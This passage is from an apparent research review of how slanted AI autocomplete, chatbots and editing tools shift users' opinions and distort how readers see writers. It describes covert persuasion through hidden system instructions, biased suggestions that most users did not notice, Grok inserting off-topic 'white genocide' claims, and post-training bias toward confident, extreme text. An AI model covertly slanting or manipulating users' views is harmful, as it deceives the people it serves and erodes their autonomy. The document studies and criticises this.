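### One mild topic and no earlier answer

The researchers didn't ask for participants' opinions before the writing task, because people who have just stated a view may feel committed to it. Not knowing these initial opinions is less of a problem because participants were randomly assigned, so the three groups should have started with similar opinions on average. But without an earlier answer, the experiment can't show which individuals changed their minds, or whether the assistants converted opponents or mainly persuaded undecided people.

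Participants reported only after the task what they had thought before it. These recollections differed between the groups in the direction of the assistant's view, with an effect size of 0.14. Since the groups were random, their actual earlier opinions should have been about the same. Some people apparently misremembered their old opinion as closer to the assistant's, which would make it hard for them to notice that they had changed their minds. Comparisons between people who initially shared the assistant's view and those who opposed it are also less reliable, because the researchers sorted participants by these recollections.

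The experiment covered one topic, chosen because most people are willing to deliberate about it. A follow-up study, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, used several topics that are more contested.

The induced bias was also very strong. At most 6% of the assistant's complete sentences could have argued the opposite side, whereas 36% of the political documents in Olmo 3's main corpus lean right. Jakesch and colleagues acknowledge that the bias was strong, but argue that the influence of a weaker one could add up because millions of people use the same commercial model and read what others have written with it. Their texts may then enter the training data of later models and strengthen the bias. The experiment did not test these effects, and the researchers thought the shift in participants' opinions was probably temporary.

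In *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), a Cornell University article published by AIhub, Jakesch called for more care in "governing the values, priorities and opinions built into" such technologies.

### Judging suggestions instead of forming ideas

The 2023 experiment couldn't show what happens between when a suggestion appears and when a writer's opinion changes. Three of its researchers and a new colleague studied this in *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026). They asked 19 people from the United States and Britain to write about social media with the same kind of slanted assistant. Immediately afterwards, each participant watched a replay of their writing session on a video call. The interviewer paused it at important moments, such as when a suggestion appeared, and asked what the participant had been thinking.

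Classic theories of writing assume that writers first search their memory for something to say and then put it into words. The participants began this way. One planned to explain how social media helps people with unusual interests find each other. But the assistant offered text whenever they paused, often while they were still thinking. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," said one participant, a trained writer who began typing faster to keep suggestions from appearing.

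Participants then decided whether they agreed with the suggestion, which took less effort than composing a sentence. Many accepted text they wouldn't have written themselves, as long as it didn't contradict their views. One person had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because "they weren't wrong". Two said that after a few sentences they trusted the assistant enough to press Tab without reading the whole suggestion.

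Participants usually edited the suggestions they accepted but kept the main idea. They shortened sentences, replaced "however" with "but" or added examples from their own lives. One participant deleted "overall" from the statement that overall, social media is good for society, because it wasn't clear to them that the benefits outweighed the harms. The essay still presented social media as good. Rejected suggestions could also influence what people wrote, since two participants responded to them by arguing the opposite on the same topic.

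Bhat and colleagues call this process reactive writing. Writers start by deciding whether they agree with a sentence on the screen instead of asking themselves what they think about the topic. Participants felt in control because they could reject or delete anything, but they had no control over which points the assistant raised. An essay written this way can leave out much of what the writer believes, even if the writer agrees with every sentence in it.

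The interviews are good evidence of how the process felt, but weaker evidence of cause and effect. The 19 participants reconstructed their thoughts from a replay, and being asked, for example, what a suggestion had made them think may have encouraged them to credit it with ideas they would have had anyway. Three of the 19 mostly found the assistant irritating, so people differ in how reactively they write.

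### Time and topics in 1,291 sessions

The researchers also reanalysed 1,291 of the writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from the model but spent only 7.5% less time writing, averaging about 249 seconds compared with 269 in the control group. In the experiment with Indian and American writers, suggestions of at most ten words cut writing time by 30% to 35%. Those writers took more of their text from the model, and shorter suggestions are also quicker to read.

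Suggestions were on screen for about 110 seconds per session. The researchers calculated that if the control group had used the same assistant, its pauses would have left suggestions on screen for only 72 seconds. They attribute the difference of roughly 40 seconds to participants reading and judging suggestions. Participants could have spent some of that time waiting, because the text appeared one letter at a time.

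The researchers used language models to sort the suggestions and posts into 20 topics, to see whether the assistant also influenced what people wrote about. The favourable assistant often mentioned global connections and access to news, while the critical one often mentioned addiction, bullying and loneliness. The posts followed the same pattern. For example, "addiction and distraction" made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text in that group's posts.

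People also wrote more about the suggested topics in their own words. When a participant had seen at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the post mentioned it were 3.97 times as high as when they had seen none. In the text that participants typed themselves, the odds were 1.65 times as high.

These ratios probably overstate the assistant's influence. A person already writing about addiction will get more suggestions about addiction, so the topics would partly match even if everyone ignored the suggestions. The difference between the groups is more convincing evidence, because the assistants were assigned at random. Bhat and colleagues say their findings are not strictly causal. They also didn't test whether people who wrote more reactively changed their opinions more, so reactive writing is a plausible but unproven explanation of the 2023 result.

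The researchers compare the assistant to a newspaper, which influences which issues its readers think about even when it can't determine their conclusions. They suggest, but did not test, a design that shows inline suggestions only when the writer's direction is clear and puts ideas that could change the topic or stance in a sidebar for writers to consult deliberately.

### Describing oneself with a slanted assistant

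An assistant can suggest some topics more often than others without taking a side on any issue. Poddar, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *AI Writing Assistants Influence Topic Choice in Self-Presentation*, asked 200 people to introduce themselves to potential guests on a website for renting out accommodation. An assistant completed their sentences using one of three versions of GPT-2, a small early model. The researchers had trained each version further on sentences from Airbnb hosts' profiles, using only those about hobbies and interests for one, work and education for another, and hospitality for the third. As in the experiment with Chinese state media, they induced the bias through training text.

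The table gives the average number of words that the 192 participants in the final analysis wrote on each topic.

| Words about | Assistant prefers hobbies | Assistant prefers work | Assistant prefers hospitality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbies and interests | 19.6 | 7.3 | 10.2 |
| Work and education | 5.6 | 14.3 | 6.2 |
| Hospitality and guests | 37.5 | 28.8 | 40.7 |

People wrote roughly twice as much about their hobbies or their work when the assistant was biased toward that topic. The effect on hospitality was weaker, perhaps because people addressing guests write about hospitality anyway.

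The text people accepted doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. In a statistical model that adjusted for how many words each person had accepted, the hobby assistant was still associated with about ten more words on hobbies than the work assistant. This agrees with the finding that people typed more of their own text on topics the social media assistant had raised, and here the assistant's preferred topic was assigned at random. However, the two researchers who sorted the sentences by topic knew which assistant each participant had used, which could have influenced how they sorted unclear cases.

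Poddar and colleagues didn't test how guests would react to the profiles. They cite earlier research showing that the topics hosts wrote about affected how much others trusted them, so the model's bias toward certain topics could gain or lose a host bookings. The profile could still be accurate, since a host with a job and a hobby can truthfully write about either.

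## Biased autocomplete and attitudes on the death penalty, fracking and other issues

The 2023 experiment used only one mild topic, so it couldn't show whether a slanted assistant changes minds on questions that people already care about. Several of the same researchers tested this in two further experiments with 2,582 participants in total, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, 2026). They preregistered both experiments, recording their plans before collecting the data. As in 2023, they induced the bias by instructing the model to favour one side.

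### An essay on standardised testing

In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about the use of standardised tests in education. Dolan (2026) describes three versions of the task in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. Some participants wrote alone. Others saw suggestions from GPT-3.5 of about 24 words that argued in favour of testing, and could press Tab to accept them. A third group had no autocomplete but read a list of the model's arguments before writing.

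Afterwards, everyone answered a survey that included unrelated questions to disguise the study's interest in their views on testing. Answers ran from 1 (no) to 5 (yes), with 3 for "not sure", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. People who used the autocomplete were, on average, almost half a point closer to the model's position than people who wrote alone. An average shift of half a point could mean that half of the participants moved one step, or that one in eight went from a firm no to a firm yes.

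A shift of that size is unlikely to be due to chance. If the three groups were equally large and the answers had a standard deviation of 1.4 points, which is typical of such scales, the margin of error would be about 0.17 points. The effect size would be roughly 0.3, compared with about 0.2 for each of the assistants in 2023.

About 30% of the people with autocomplete accepted none of the suggested text. Dolan and Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* both report that these people's attitudes shifted too. Williams-Ceci's own statement to Dolan, that attitudes shifted "even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions", is less clear, because it could mean merely that the average shifted with these people included. If they hadn't shifted at all, the other 70% would have had to shift by about 0.64 points to produce the average of 0.45.

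The participants who accepted no text chose to ignore the suggestions, so they and the control group are no longer randomly assigned groups. In 2023, participants accepted less text when the assistant opposed their view. If the same happened here, the people who accepted nothing included more critics of testing than the control group did, which would make a shift in favour of testing harder to detect among them. The error could also be in the opposite direction, since firm supporters of testing may ignore an assistant because they already know what to write.

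The autocomplete also had a stronger effect than the list of arguments. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that the influence comes partly from people working the biased viewpoints into their own writing. An earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, concludes only that the information in the suggestions doesn't fully explain the effect.

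The cautious version seems safer. A list read once before writing is easy to skim and forget, while autocomplete presents an argument at each pause and fits it to the sentence the writer has just begun, so people may have paid more attention to the autocomplete arguments. A group that saw the same suggestions at the same moments but couldn't accept them would help separate the effect of attention from the effect of writing. The 30% who accepted no suggestions resemble such a group, but they made that choice themselves and weren't randomly assigned.

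### Four contested issues and an earlier answer

In the second experiment, researchers randomly assigned 1,097 people to write about one of four topics: the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms, or fracking. GPT-4 generated suggestions that leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. For example, when one participant began an essay on the death penalty with "In my view", the assistant suggested that it should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

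The researchers had asked for participants' opinions weeks earlier, and the delay made participants less likely to repeat their first answer just to be consistent. People who wrote with the assistant moved from their original position towards the assistant's, while the control group didn't move. This is direct evidence of change within individuals, which the 2023 experiment lacked.

The death penalty is also a much harder test than social media, because many people have a settled view of it. An assistant that shifts opinion on such questions is more worrying than one that sways people who had hardly thought about the subject. However, each topic had only about 270 writers, divided among several conditions, so the experiment is better evidence of an average effect than of how the effect differs across the four issues.

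One weakness is that the control group had no assistant, and the researchers didn't test opposite slants on the same question as they had in 2023. But merely having an assistant could explain these results only if it made people more liberal on some issues and more conservative on others, which seems unlikely.

Most participants did not notice the slant. Roughly three-quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that it had influenced their thinking or their arguments. As in 2023, the question about the suggestions combined balance with reasonableness. The answers about influence are more informative because opinions did shift, but the average could have shifted even if many of the people who denied being influenced were right.

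### Why writing might change an opinion

If someone unsure about fracking accepts a suggested sentence claiming that it lowers energy prices, and later reports a more favourable opinion, they may simply have learned a new argument. Williams-Ceci offered Dolan three other explanations. Under cognitive dissonance, the writer is uncomfortable that the essay conflicts with their opinion, so they change the opinion to match. Under self-perception, the writer infers their opinion from what they wrote. Under biased scanning, the arguments for fracking are fresher in the writer's mind than the arguments against it when they take the survey.

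Williams-Ceci acknowledged that the experiments were not designed to distinguish between these explanations. Still, the explanations lead to different expectations about two of the results.

| Explanation | Should people who accept no text shift? | Should a debriefing reduce the shift? |
|---|---|---|
| New information | Yes | Possibly, if people come to distrust the arguments |
| Cognitive dissonance | Only if they wrote against their own view anyway | Yes, because they can blame the assistant |
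| Self-perception | Only if their own sentences took on the slant | Yes, because the essay reveals less about them |
| Biased scanning | Yes | Not much, because the arguments stay in mind |

The attitudes of people who accepted none of the autocomplete suggestions still shifted, and debriefing didn't reduce the shift, so biased scanning best fits these results. New information in the suggestions could also explain both results, but it doesn't easily explain why the same arguments had less effect when presented as a list.

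The evidence against self-perception is weaker than the table suggests, because suggestions can slant what people write even when they accept none of them. Bhat and colleagues reanalyzed the 2023 sessions and found that each additional suggestion on a topic was associated with about two more words on that topic in the text participants typed themselves. Someone who accepted no suggestions about energy prices might still have written a paragraph on the subject.

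Cognitive dissonance theory has problems too. Psychologists have traditionally tested it by having people write essays against their own views. The theory predicts that people's opinions will change more when they feel free to refuse, because then they can't blame the instructions. The evidence for this once looked very strong, but a 1983 experiment that found an effect size of 2.40 had only ten people in each group.

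Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated that experiment with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. Stressing that participation was voluntary made no significant difference to their attitudes. But people who argued against their own view reported significantly different attitudes from people who wrote a neutral essay. So one-sided writing can change reported opinions without any AI, apparently for a reason other than the one dissonance theory proposes.

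The conditions for dissonance may also be rare in co-writing. The participants Bhat and colleagues interviewed mostly accepted sentences they agreed with, which leaves little conflict to resolve. Their descriptions sound more like biased scanning. One said a suggestion had turned their thoughts towards the disadvantages of social media, and added, "I started thinking less about the pros". Another said they wouldn't have thought of misinformation or hate speech without the assistant.

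The interviews also suggest a possible explanation that Williams-Ceci doesn't mention. One participant began to believe the assistant because its polished sentences made it seem knowledgeable. Trust in the assistant would explain why people who accepted none of its suggestions still shifted their views. It wouldn't explain why the arguments had a weaker effect when presented as a list, unless they looked less authoritative in that form.

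A further experiment could test biased scanning by asking half of the writers to think of arguments for the other side just before the survey. This exercise should shrink the shift in attitudes if the shift comes from what is fresh in people's minds, but have less effect if people have drawn a conclusion about themselves from their essay.

### Warnings before and after

Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected that telling people about the bias would protect them, as similar interventions have against misinformation. In the second experiment, they warned some participants before they wrote and debriefed others immediately afterwards. Neither significantly reduced the shift in attitudes.

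The failed debriefing also matters for research ethics, because scientists who deceive participants usually explain the deception at the end and rely on the explanation to undo its effects. Here, participants learned that the assistant had been biased and still reported the shifted opinion.

A brief warning did make chatbots less persuasive in two experiments reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026). The researchers asked 3,208 Americans for an opinion on a political issue, then had them talk to a model that argued against that opinion. Some participants first read that language models can sound confident, may be following instructions to persuade, and may emphasise one side of an issue. Across both experiments, warnings cut opinion change by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%).

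The separate results are less clear-cut than the combined figure. In the first experiment, with GPT-4.1 and housing policy, the warning reduced the shift by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale. In the second, with Grok 4.5 and 15 issues, it reduced the shift by 3.2 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Also telling people which side the model would take had about the same effect (3.5 points). Trust in generative AI did not fall significantly, so the warning didn't work by making people suspicious of the technology in general.

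The wording of the warnings may partly explain the contrast with autocomplete. Naaman describes the autocomplete warning as one about bias, while Science News likens it to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. A notice about mistakes gives people no reason to doubt an argument that is accurate but one-sided, which is the problem Orchinik and Rand's warning described.

The autocomplete experiment may also have been too small to detect whether warnings partly reduced the shift. If it divided its participants equally among four groups (no assistant, assistant only, warning and debriefing), each had about 274 people. If individual changes had a standard deviation of one point, a warning that halved the shift would have produced a significant result only about three times in four. A warning that cut it by a third would have gone undetected more often. So there is strong evidence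 that warnings don't eliminate the shift, but weaker evidence that they don't reduce it.

Warnings may work better in conversations than in writing. In a conversation, a warning reminds people to argue back against what somebody else says. Someone writing with autocomplete may reject every false suggestion and still be left with true ones that all favour one side, and a warning doesn't supply the missing arguments.

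Some people resist biased suggestions without any warning. One writer whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed noticed how positive the suggestions were and concluded, "I know not to use those". But this writer already held a strong opposing view. Williams-Ceci wonders whether warnings would work if they appeared alongside the biased suggestions rather than before or after the task.

### Eight weeks with a covert chatbot

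An experiment on everyday chatbot use produced a much smaller effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to different versions for another eight weeks.

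For 1,422 people, the researchers gave the model hidden instructions to argue against each person's position on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions. The model was to do so in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject came up naturally. Everyone else used the chatbot without these instructions. The researchers assigned 632 people from this second group to have a single conversation during the final survey in which a chatbot openly argued against their view. Of these, 514 answered the survey. Everyone else who took the survey chatted about autumn.

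| | Covert persuasion over eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect size (95% interval) | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Shift in support in a hypothetical ballot (95% interval) | 1 percentage point (-1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Typical length of the text about basic income | 54 words per conversation that raised it | 212 words |

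The covert effect was small partly because the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income, which came up in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. After five weeks, only a third of that group had encountered the topic, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Despite these changes, 40% never saw basic income mentioned.

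The rarity of persuasive messages only partly explains the small effect. When Velez and colleagues adjusted for the people who received no persuasive message, the effect size only doubled to 0.07, a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The third of participants with the most predicted openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest (1.87 against 0.78 on average), but their opinions didn't shift more. A passing remark in an answer about household budgets is evidently much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

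The models could persuade people. In a test before the main experiment, a single conversation about basic income shifted opinion by an effect size of 0.56 with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude.

The comparison of 1 point with 21 probably exaggerates the advantage of open persuasion. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation within minutes, whereas many people in the covert group had last seen an argument days or weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for an argument in the 24 hours before the final survey, the covert effect size was 0.10, still less than a third of the 0.36 for the open conversation. These people were not a random group, however. People in the open conversation also answered the same questions just before and after it, which made the purpose easy to guess. Some may therefore have given the answer they thought the researchers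 wanted.

### Why autocomplete resembles the open conversation

The open conversation moved opinion by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, and biased autocomplete moved it by almost half a point. The studies differ in their issues and participants, so the close match may be a coincidence. But autocomplete's effect was clearly closer to the open conversation's than to the covert chatbot's, even though most writers didn't notice that the suggestions were meant to persuade them.

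The likely reason is that the writer chooses the topic. A chatbot would risk seeming strange if it brought up fracking outside a conversation about energy. An autocomplete tool can suggest an argument at every pause once someone starts an essay on fracking. The writer is also forming sentences about the issue, while the chatbot user is thinking about something else and has no reason to use the remark.

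Users may also notice bias more easily in a chatbot's answers than in autocomplete suggestions. An argument for basic income can look out of place in an unrelated answer, but someone using autocomplete to write an essay on fracking has asked for arguments about fracking. People found even the restrained chatbot slightly more biased and more intent on persuading than the unmodified one (effect sizes of 0.12 and 0.13), and they were less willing to keep using it.

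Autocomplete's reach is also limited because it can only shift the opinions of people who write about the issue. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis which found that 5.75% of American conversations with Claude in September 2026 touched on politics, public policy or social issues. On their own platform, abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations. If 2% of a tool's users write about an issue and each moves by half a point, the average shift across all users is 0.01 points, which is smaller than the shift the covert chatbot produced.

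Naaman told Science News that flipping an election takes only "20,000 people in Pennsylvania". To change 20,000 votes there, an assistant would have to reach about 95,000 people if it changed votes as effectively as the open conversation changed support for basic income, or two million if it was only as effective as the covert chatbot. Both figures are probably too low, because preferences in a major election are harder to change than views on basic income, which Velez and colleagues chose because few people have firm views on it.

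The autocomplete result also depends on a strong, deliberate slant. Naaman thinks real products could have one too, and in a statement quoted by Scientific American he calls bias "explicitly built into AI interactions" a "very plausible scenario". There is some precedent. In May 2025, as Velez and colleagues recall, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Those claims were easy to spot because they had nothing to do with the questions, but a slanted sentence in an essay on the same topic would be harder to notice.

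When a tool's bias is learned from training data, the slant may be weaker or absent. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a paper on gender bias in student writing, discusses a German study in which students reviewed one another's work with an AI assistant. Neither the assistant's suggestions nor the students' texts showed a significant gender bias, probably because there was no bias to pass on. This null result concerns what students wrote, not what they believed, but it is a reason not to assume that autocomplete generally shifts attitudes by half a point.

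### How long the shift lasts

Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured opinions only in the same session, so their result doesn't show whether the shift lasts or builds up with repeated use. The closest evidence comes from a pilot on nearly the same subject as the 2023 essays, which Velez and colleagues ran on their chatbot before the main experiment. For about a week, hidden instructions made the model either argue that social media benefits mental health or give a balanced account. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with it, then repeated five survey questions for two months.

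| Time after the first survey | Effect size |
|---|---|
| First survey, during the pilot | 0.17 |
| 3 weeks | 0.10 |
| 5 to 8 weeks | 0.06 to 0.08 |
| About 9 weeks | 0.03 |

The first figure is close to the effect sizes of about 0.2 from 2023. Most of the shift had disappeared after nine weeks, and the rest was no longer statistically significant. This suggests that the effect of a single session of slanted co-writing would also wear off over weeks rather than hours, although people who write an essay may remember its arguments longer than people who only chat.

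Eight weeks after the first survey, people who had used the one-sided version were still less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful to mental health (effect size about 0.1). By then, there was no clear difference in whether they thought social media does more good than harm. People may retain a claim about the evidence after the arguments around it have faded. The result could also be chance, because it came from one of five questions in an analysis that the researchers hadn't preregistered.

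An assistant might also make people less sure of an opinion without reversing it. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers had a model try to either strengthen or weaken participants' views on issues such as housing and immigration. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but the researchers found no evidence that they could increase it. A survey that records only a position from 1 to 5 would miss much of this effect.

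Regular users of a writing tool would encounter its bias again before the first shift in their views had faded. In the main experiment by Velez and colleagues, weekly surveys showed no clear sign that covert persuasion accumulated, but most participants saw too few arguments for this to be a good test of daily co-writing. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks after the experiment ended, which would have shown how much of the 21-point shift remained, but they cancelled it because the covert effect was so small.

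## AI editing that changes what a text says and how its author is seen

In the experiments on autocomplete and attitudes, researchers gave an assistant a slant and measured its effect on the writer. Ordinary commercial models, with no hidden instructions, can also change how readers see a writer. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues studied this with 2,939 writers and almost 20,000 readers in the UK in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026). Distortion here means a systematic difference between the impressions readers get from a person's AI-assisted text and from that person's own text.

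### The same opinion, written twice

In the main study, in June and July 2025, 1,501 writers each gave their opinion on three political propositions drawn at random from a pool of 100. The pool contained as many clearly left-wing propositions as clearly right-wing ones. One proposition was that the UK should mandate COVID-19 vaccinations.

Writers expressed each opinion by rating their agreement from 0 to 100, listing at least two reasons as bullet points, and writing a paragraph of at least 100 words. One of three models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT) then produced its own paragraph from just one of these inputs. It drafted a paragraph from scratch if it received the rating or the bullet points. If it received the writer's paragraph, it was instructed to "rewrite" or "improve" it without changing the length. Every writer encountered all three models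 and all three kinds of input.

Writers could then edit the AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion. Finally, they chose which of the two paragraphs they would rather use to explain their view to someone.

Another 10,017 people read the paragraphs without knowing who had written them or that AI was involved. Each reader rated ten paragraphs on 29 attributes, including the clarity of the text and the writer's political stance, mood, education and income. On average, ten readers rated each paragraph.

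This design avoids a common problem in research on AI writing, which is that people who use AI a lot differ from people who don't. The same person supplied both paragraphs on the same proposition, so a consistent difference in ratings must come from the AI's involvement.

### More extreme, more confident and better educated

On scales from 0 to 100, AI assistance made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme in their views, 7.8 points more confident and 3.7 points less angry. It also made their text seem 23.4 points more informative. Readers thought the writers had more education and higher incomes, too. These averages include any edits the writers made. The three models distorted perceptions in similar ways, though all are now old.

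A shift of 4.5 points is small for any one paragraph, and readers often disagree by more than that. But readers' errors tend to cancel out over many texts, whereas this shift goes in the same direction each time.

Röttger and colleagues found that AI assistance made readers' impressions of writers less accurate. They compared these impressions with the writers' own answers to the same questions, such as how confident they were. This tested whether the AI paragraph might be the more faithful one, since a model could correct the timid wording of someone with a firm opinion.

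The polarising effect was strongest when the model worked from bullet points, and it reached 7.4 points in a later study that used only bullet points. This may be because a list of reasons shows which side a person is on but not how firmly. A writer who agrees with a proposition at 60 out of 100 and one who agrees at 95 might list the same two reasons, so the model has to guess how strongly each agrees. The numerical rating gives this directly, and a finished paragraph usually gives some indication of it.

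Writers did little to correct these changes. They edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs and preferred the AI version to their own 63% of the time. Yet about 69% objected to the idea of AI making them seem more extreme, and about 45% objected to seeming more moderate. They were most accepting of AI making their writing clearer and more relevant.

These answers are compatible if writers didn't notice the distortion, or noticed it but valued the clearer text more. Writers know what they meant, so it is hard for them to judge how a stranger will read the paragraph. Nothing important depended on the text, and Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that people may check a draft more carefully when their job or reputation is at stake.

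### Warnings, instructions and a choice of drafts

To test whether the writers had chosen as they did because they didn't know about the distortions, the researchers repeated the task with 669 new writers and showed most of them a warning. It appeared before they edited the AI paragraph and again before they chose between the two. One version listed two welcome distortions (clearer and more relevant writing), another listed two unwelcome ones (seeming more extreme and less open to changing one's mind), and a third listed all four.

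Writers still preferred the AI text. Each group had only about 160 writers, who each made three choices, so the study could easily have missed a drop of five percentage points in this preference, though it would probably have detected a drop of ten. The warnings were also hard to act on, because they told writers that AI text tends to seem more extreme without showing which sentences caused this or by how much.

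A third study, with 769 writers, tried to change the drafts instead. In one condition, the researchers added 113 words to the model's instructions, explaining that AI assistance makes writers seem more extreme and that most writers dislike this, and asking the model not to distort the writer's stance. This did not significantly reduce the polarising effect (p = 0.08), though the result does not rule out a small improvement. To follow the instruction, the model would have had to predict how strangers would read a paragraph it had not seen before.

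The other condition, reranking, supplied an estimate of that. The researchers used the ratings from the main study to train two reward models, programs that predict readers' impressions. The first predicts what stance readers will perceive in a given paragraph. The second uses a writer's bullet points to predict what stance readers would perceive in the paragraph the writer would produce alone. The writing model then produces several candidate paragraphs, and the system picks the one whose predicted stance best matches the prediction for the writer's own text.

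Suppose the second reward model predicts that readers would place the writer's own paragraph at 70, on a scale where 50 is neutral. The first reward model places three candidates at 82, 74 and 65, so the first two are 12 and 4 points too extreme, and the third is 5 points too moderate. The system multiplies each excess by 0.688 and each shortfall by 0.448, weights based on the shares of writers who objected to each kind of distortion. The penalties are 8.3, 2.8 and 2.2, so the system picks the third candidate even though the second is slightly closer to 70.

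The formula compares only distances from the midpoint, so a draft that argued the opposite side with the right strength would pass, although a model working from the writer's own reasons is unlikely to produce one. The reward models' predictions were also rough, with average errors of about 6 points for the first model and about 9 for the second, which is as large as the distortion they were meant to remove.

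Reranking cut the polarising effect by 54.6%, from 7.4 points to 3.4, but writers strictly preferred the AI paragraph in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%.

Röttger and colleagues attribute the fall to side effects of reranking. Readers who find a writer more extreme also tend to find that writer more confident (correlation 0.60), clearer (0.52) and more knowledgeable (0.28). Reranking made the drafts less extreme, but it also reduced the gains in confidence and clarity by about 27% each and the gain in apparent knowledge by 17%. The attributes most closely correlated with extremity changed the most.

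Part of the fall in appeal may be due to how the reranked drafts were produced. The researchers prompted the model for several alternatives in one reply, which may have made the drafts less polished. A control condition that chose at random among the same candidates would show how much of the lost appeal came from removing the distortion. If most of it did, developers would have little commercial reason to offer a less distorting tool, as the researchers fear.

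### Trust and persuasion among readers

A wrong impression of a stranger matters more if people act on it. In the fourth study, 802 new readers played a trust game with real money. Each reader saw a paragraph, received 20p and decided how much of it to give to the paragraph's author. The researchers told readers that the author would get three times that amount and could return any share of it, so readers who trusted the author should give more. In fact, every reader got back one and a half times what they had given.

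In the fifth study, 7,996 people stated their positions on five propositions. They then read a paragraph about each of four propositions and an unrelated text for the fifth, and stated their positions again.

Both studies used 400 pairs of paragraphs from the main study. Half were the pairs in which AI had changed readers' ratings least, and half were those in which it had changed them most.

| Advantage of AI-assisted text over the writers' own | Low-distortion pairs | High-distortion pairs | All pairs |
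|---|---|---|---|
| Extra money given to the author (out of 20p) | 0.58p | 2.49p | 1.56p |
| Extra shift towards the paragraph's stance (0 to 100 scale) | Not significant | 2.87 points | 1.41 points |

The AI-assisted and unassisted paragraphs came from the same people, so the extra trust did not reflect any difference between the authors. The persuasive advantage of 1.41 points out of 100 is modest, equivalent to about 0.06 on the five-point scale used in the autocomplete experiments. However, it is in addition to any persuasive effect of the unassisted paragraphs.

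Röttger and colleagues argue that distortion specifically causes these effects, because the effects were largest where AI had changed perceptions most. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the overall advantage. They measured distortion as the average change across 20 attributes, including how clear and informative the text seemed. The high-distortion pairs are therefore probably those in which the person's paragraph was especially weak and the model had the most to improve. Readers may simply trust and believe well-written paragraphs more. An experiment that varied how extreme a paragraph seemed while keeping its clarity constant would separate the two explanations.

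### Approval ratings as a likely cause

Nobody instructed the three models to make people sound extreme or well educated, so this is a learned bias. It may come less from the pretraining corpus than the political leanings discussed earlier do. Röttger and colleagues think it most likely arises in post-training. The people who rate answers may prefer text that seems informed, confident or upbeat, and the model then writes that way for everyone. The writers also preferred the AI paragraphs, which fits this explanation.

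Abdulhai and colleagues suggest a similar cause. They argue that training on the approval of many people rewards text that most readers find convincing but gives the model no incentive to preserve what a particular user meant. They compare the result to clickbait.

Neither team compared a base model with its post-trained version, which would be the direct test. The closest evidence is about style. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave base models and their post-trained versions the same human-written openings, then compared each continuation with the human's own. They used news, fiction, scientific abstracts, college essays and opinion pieces, and kept the lengths similar.

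Their first measure was how much of each continuation also appears word for word in a large collection of text from before 2023. For every word, they found the longest sequence starting with that word that occurs in the collection, then averaged the lengths. If a five-word text consists of a familiar three-word phrase followed by a familiar two-word phrase, the lengths are 3, 2, 1, 2 and 1, and the average is 1.8. Human text scored highest, base models second and post-trained models lowest in all five genres. Their second measure was whether AI-detection software flagged the text. The detector Pangram flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' texts but only 9.2% of the base models'.

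Post-training therefore moves text away from ordinary human writing. The detection gap may exaggerate this shift, because developers probably train detectors mostly on text from finished assistants. The word-for-word measure doesn't have that problem, but its result was weaker for opinion pieces, the genre closest to the political paragraphs. Anand and colleagues also didn't measure stance or how readers saw the author.

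The corpus could still contribute to the distortion. People who publish opinion columns are presumably more certain and more fluent than the average person with a view on vaccination, and a model trained on their columns would write opinion paragraphs the same way, even before it was trained on human ratings. Repeating the reader study with each training stage of an open model such as Olmo 3 would show how much of the distortion is present in the base model.

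### Essays that took no side

While Röttger and colleagues found that AI makes people seem more opinionated, Abdulhai and colleagues found that it makes essays more neutral. They asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Of these, 55 were randomly chosen to use GPT-4o mini however they liked, and the other 45 wrote without AI.

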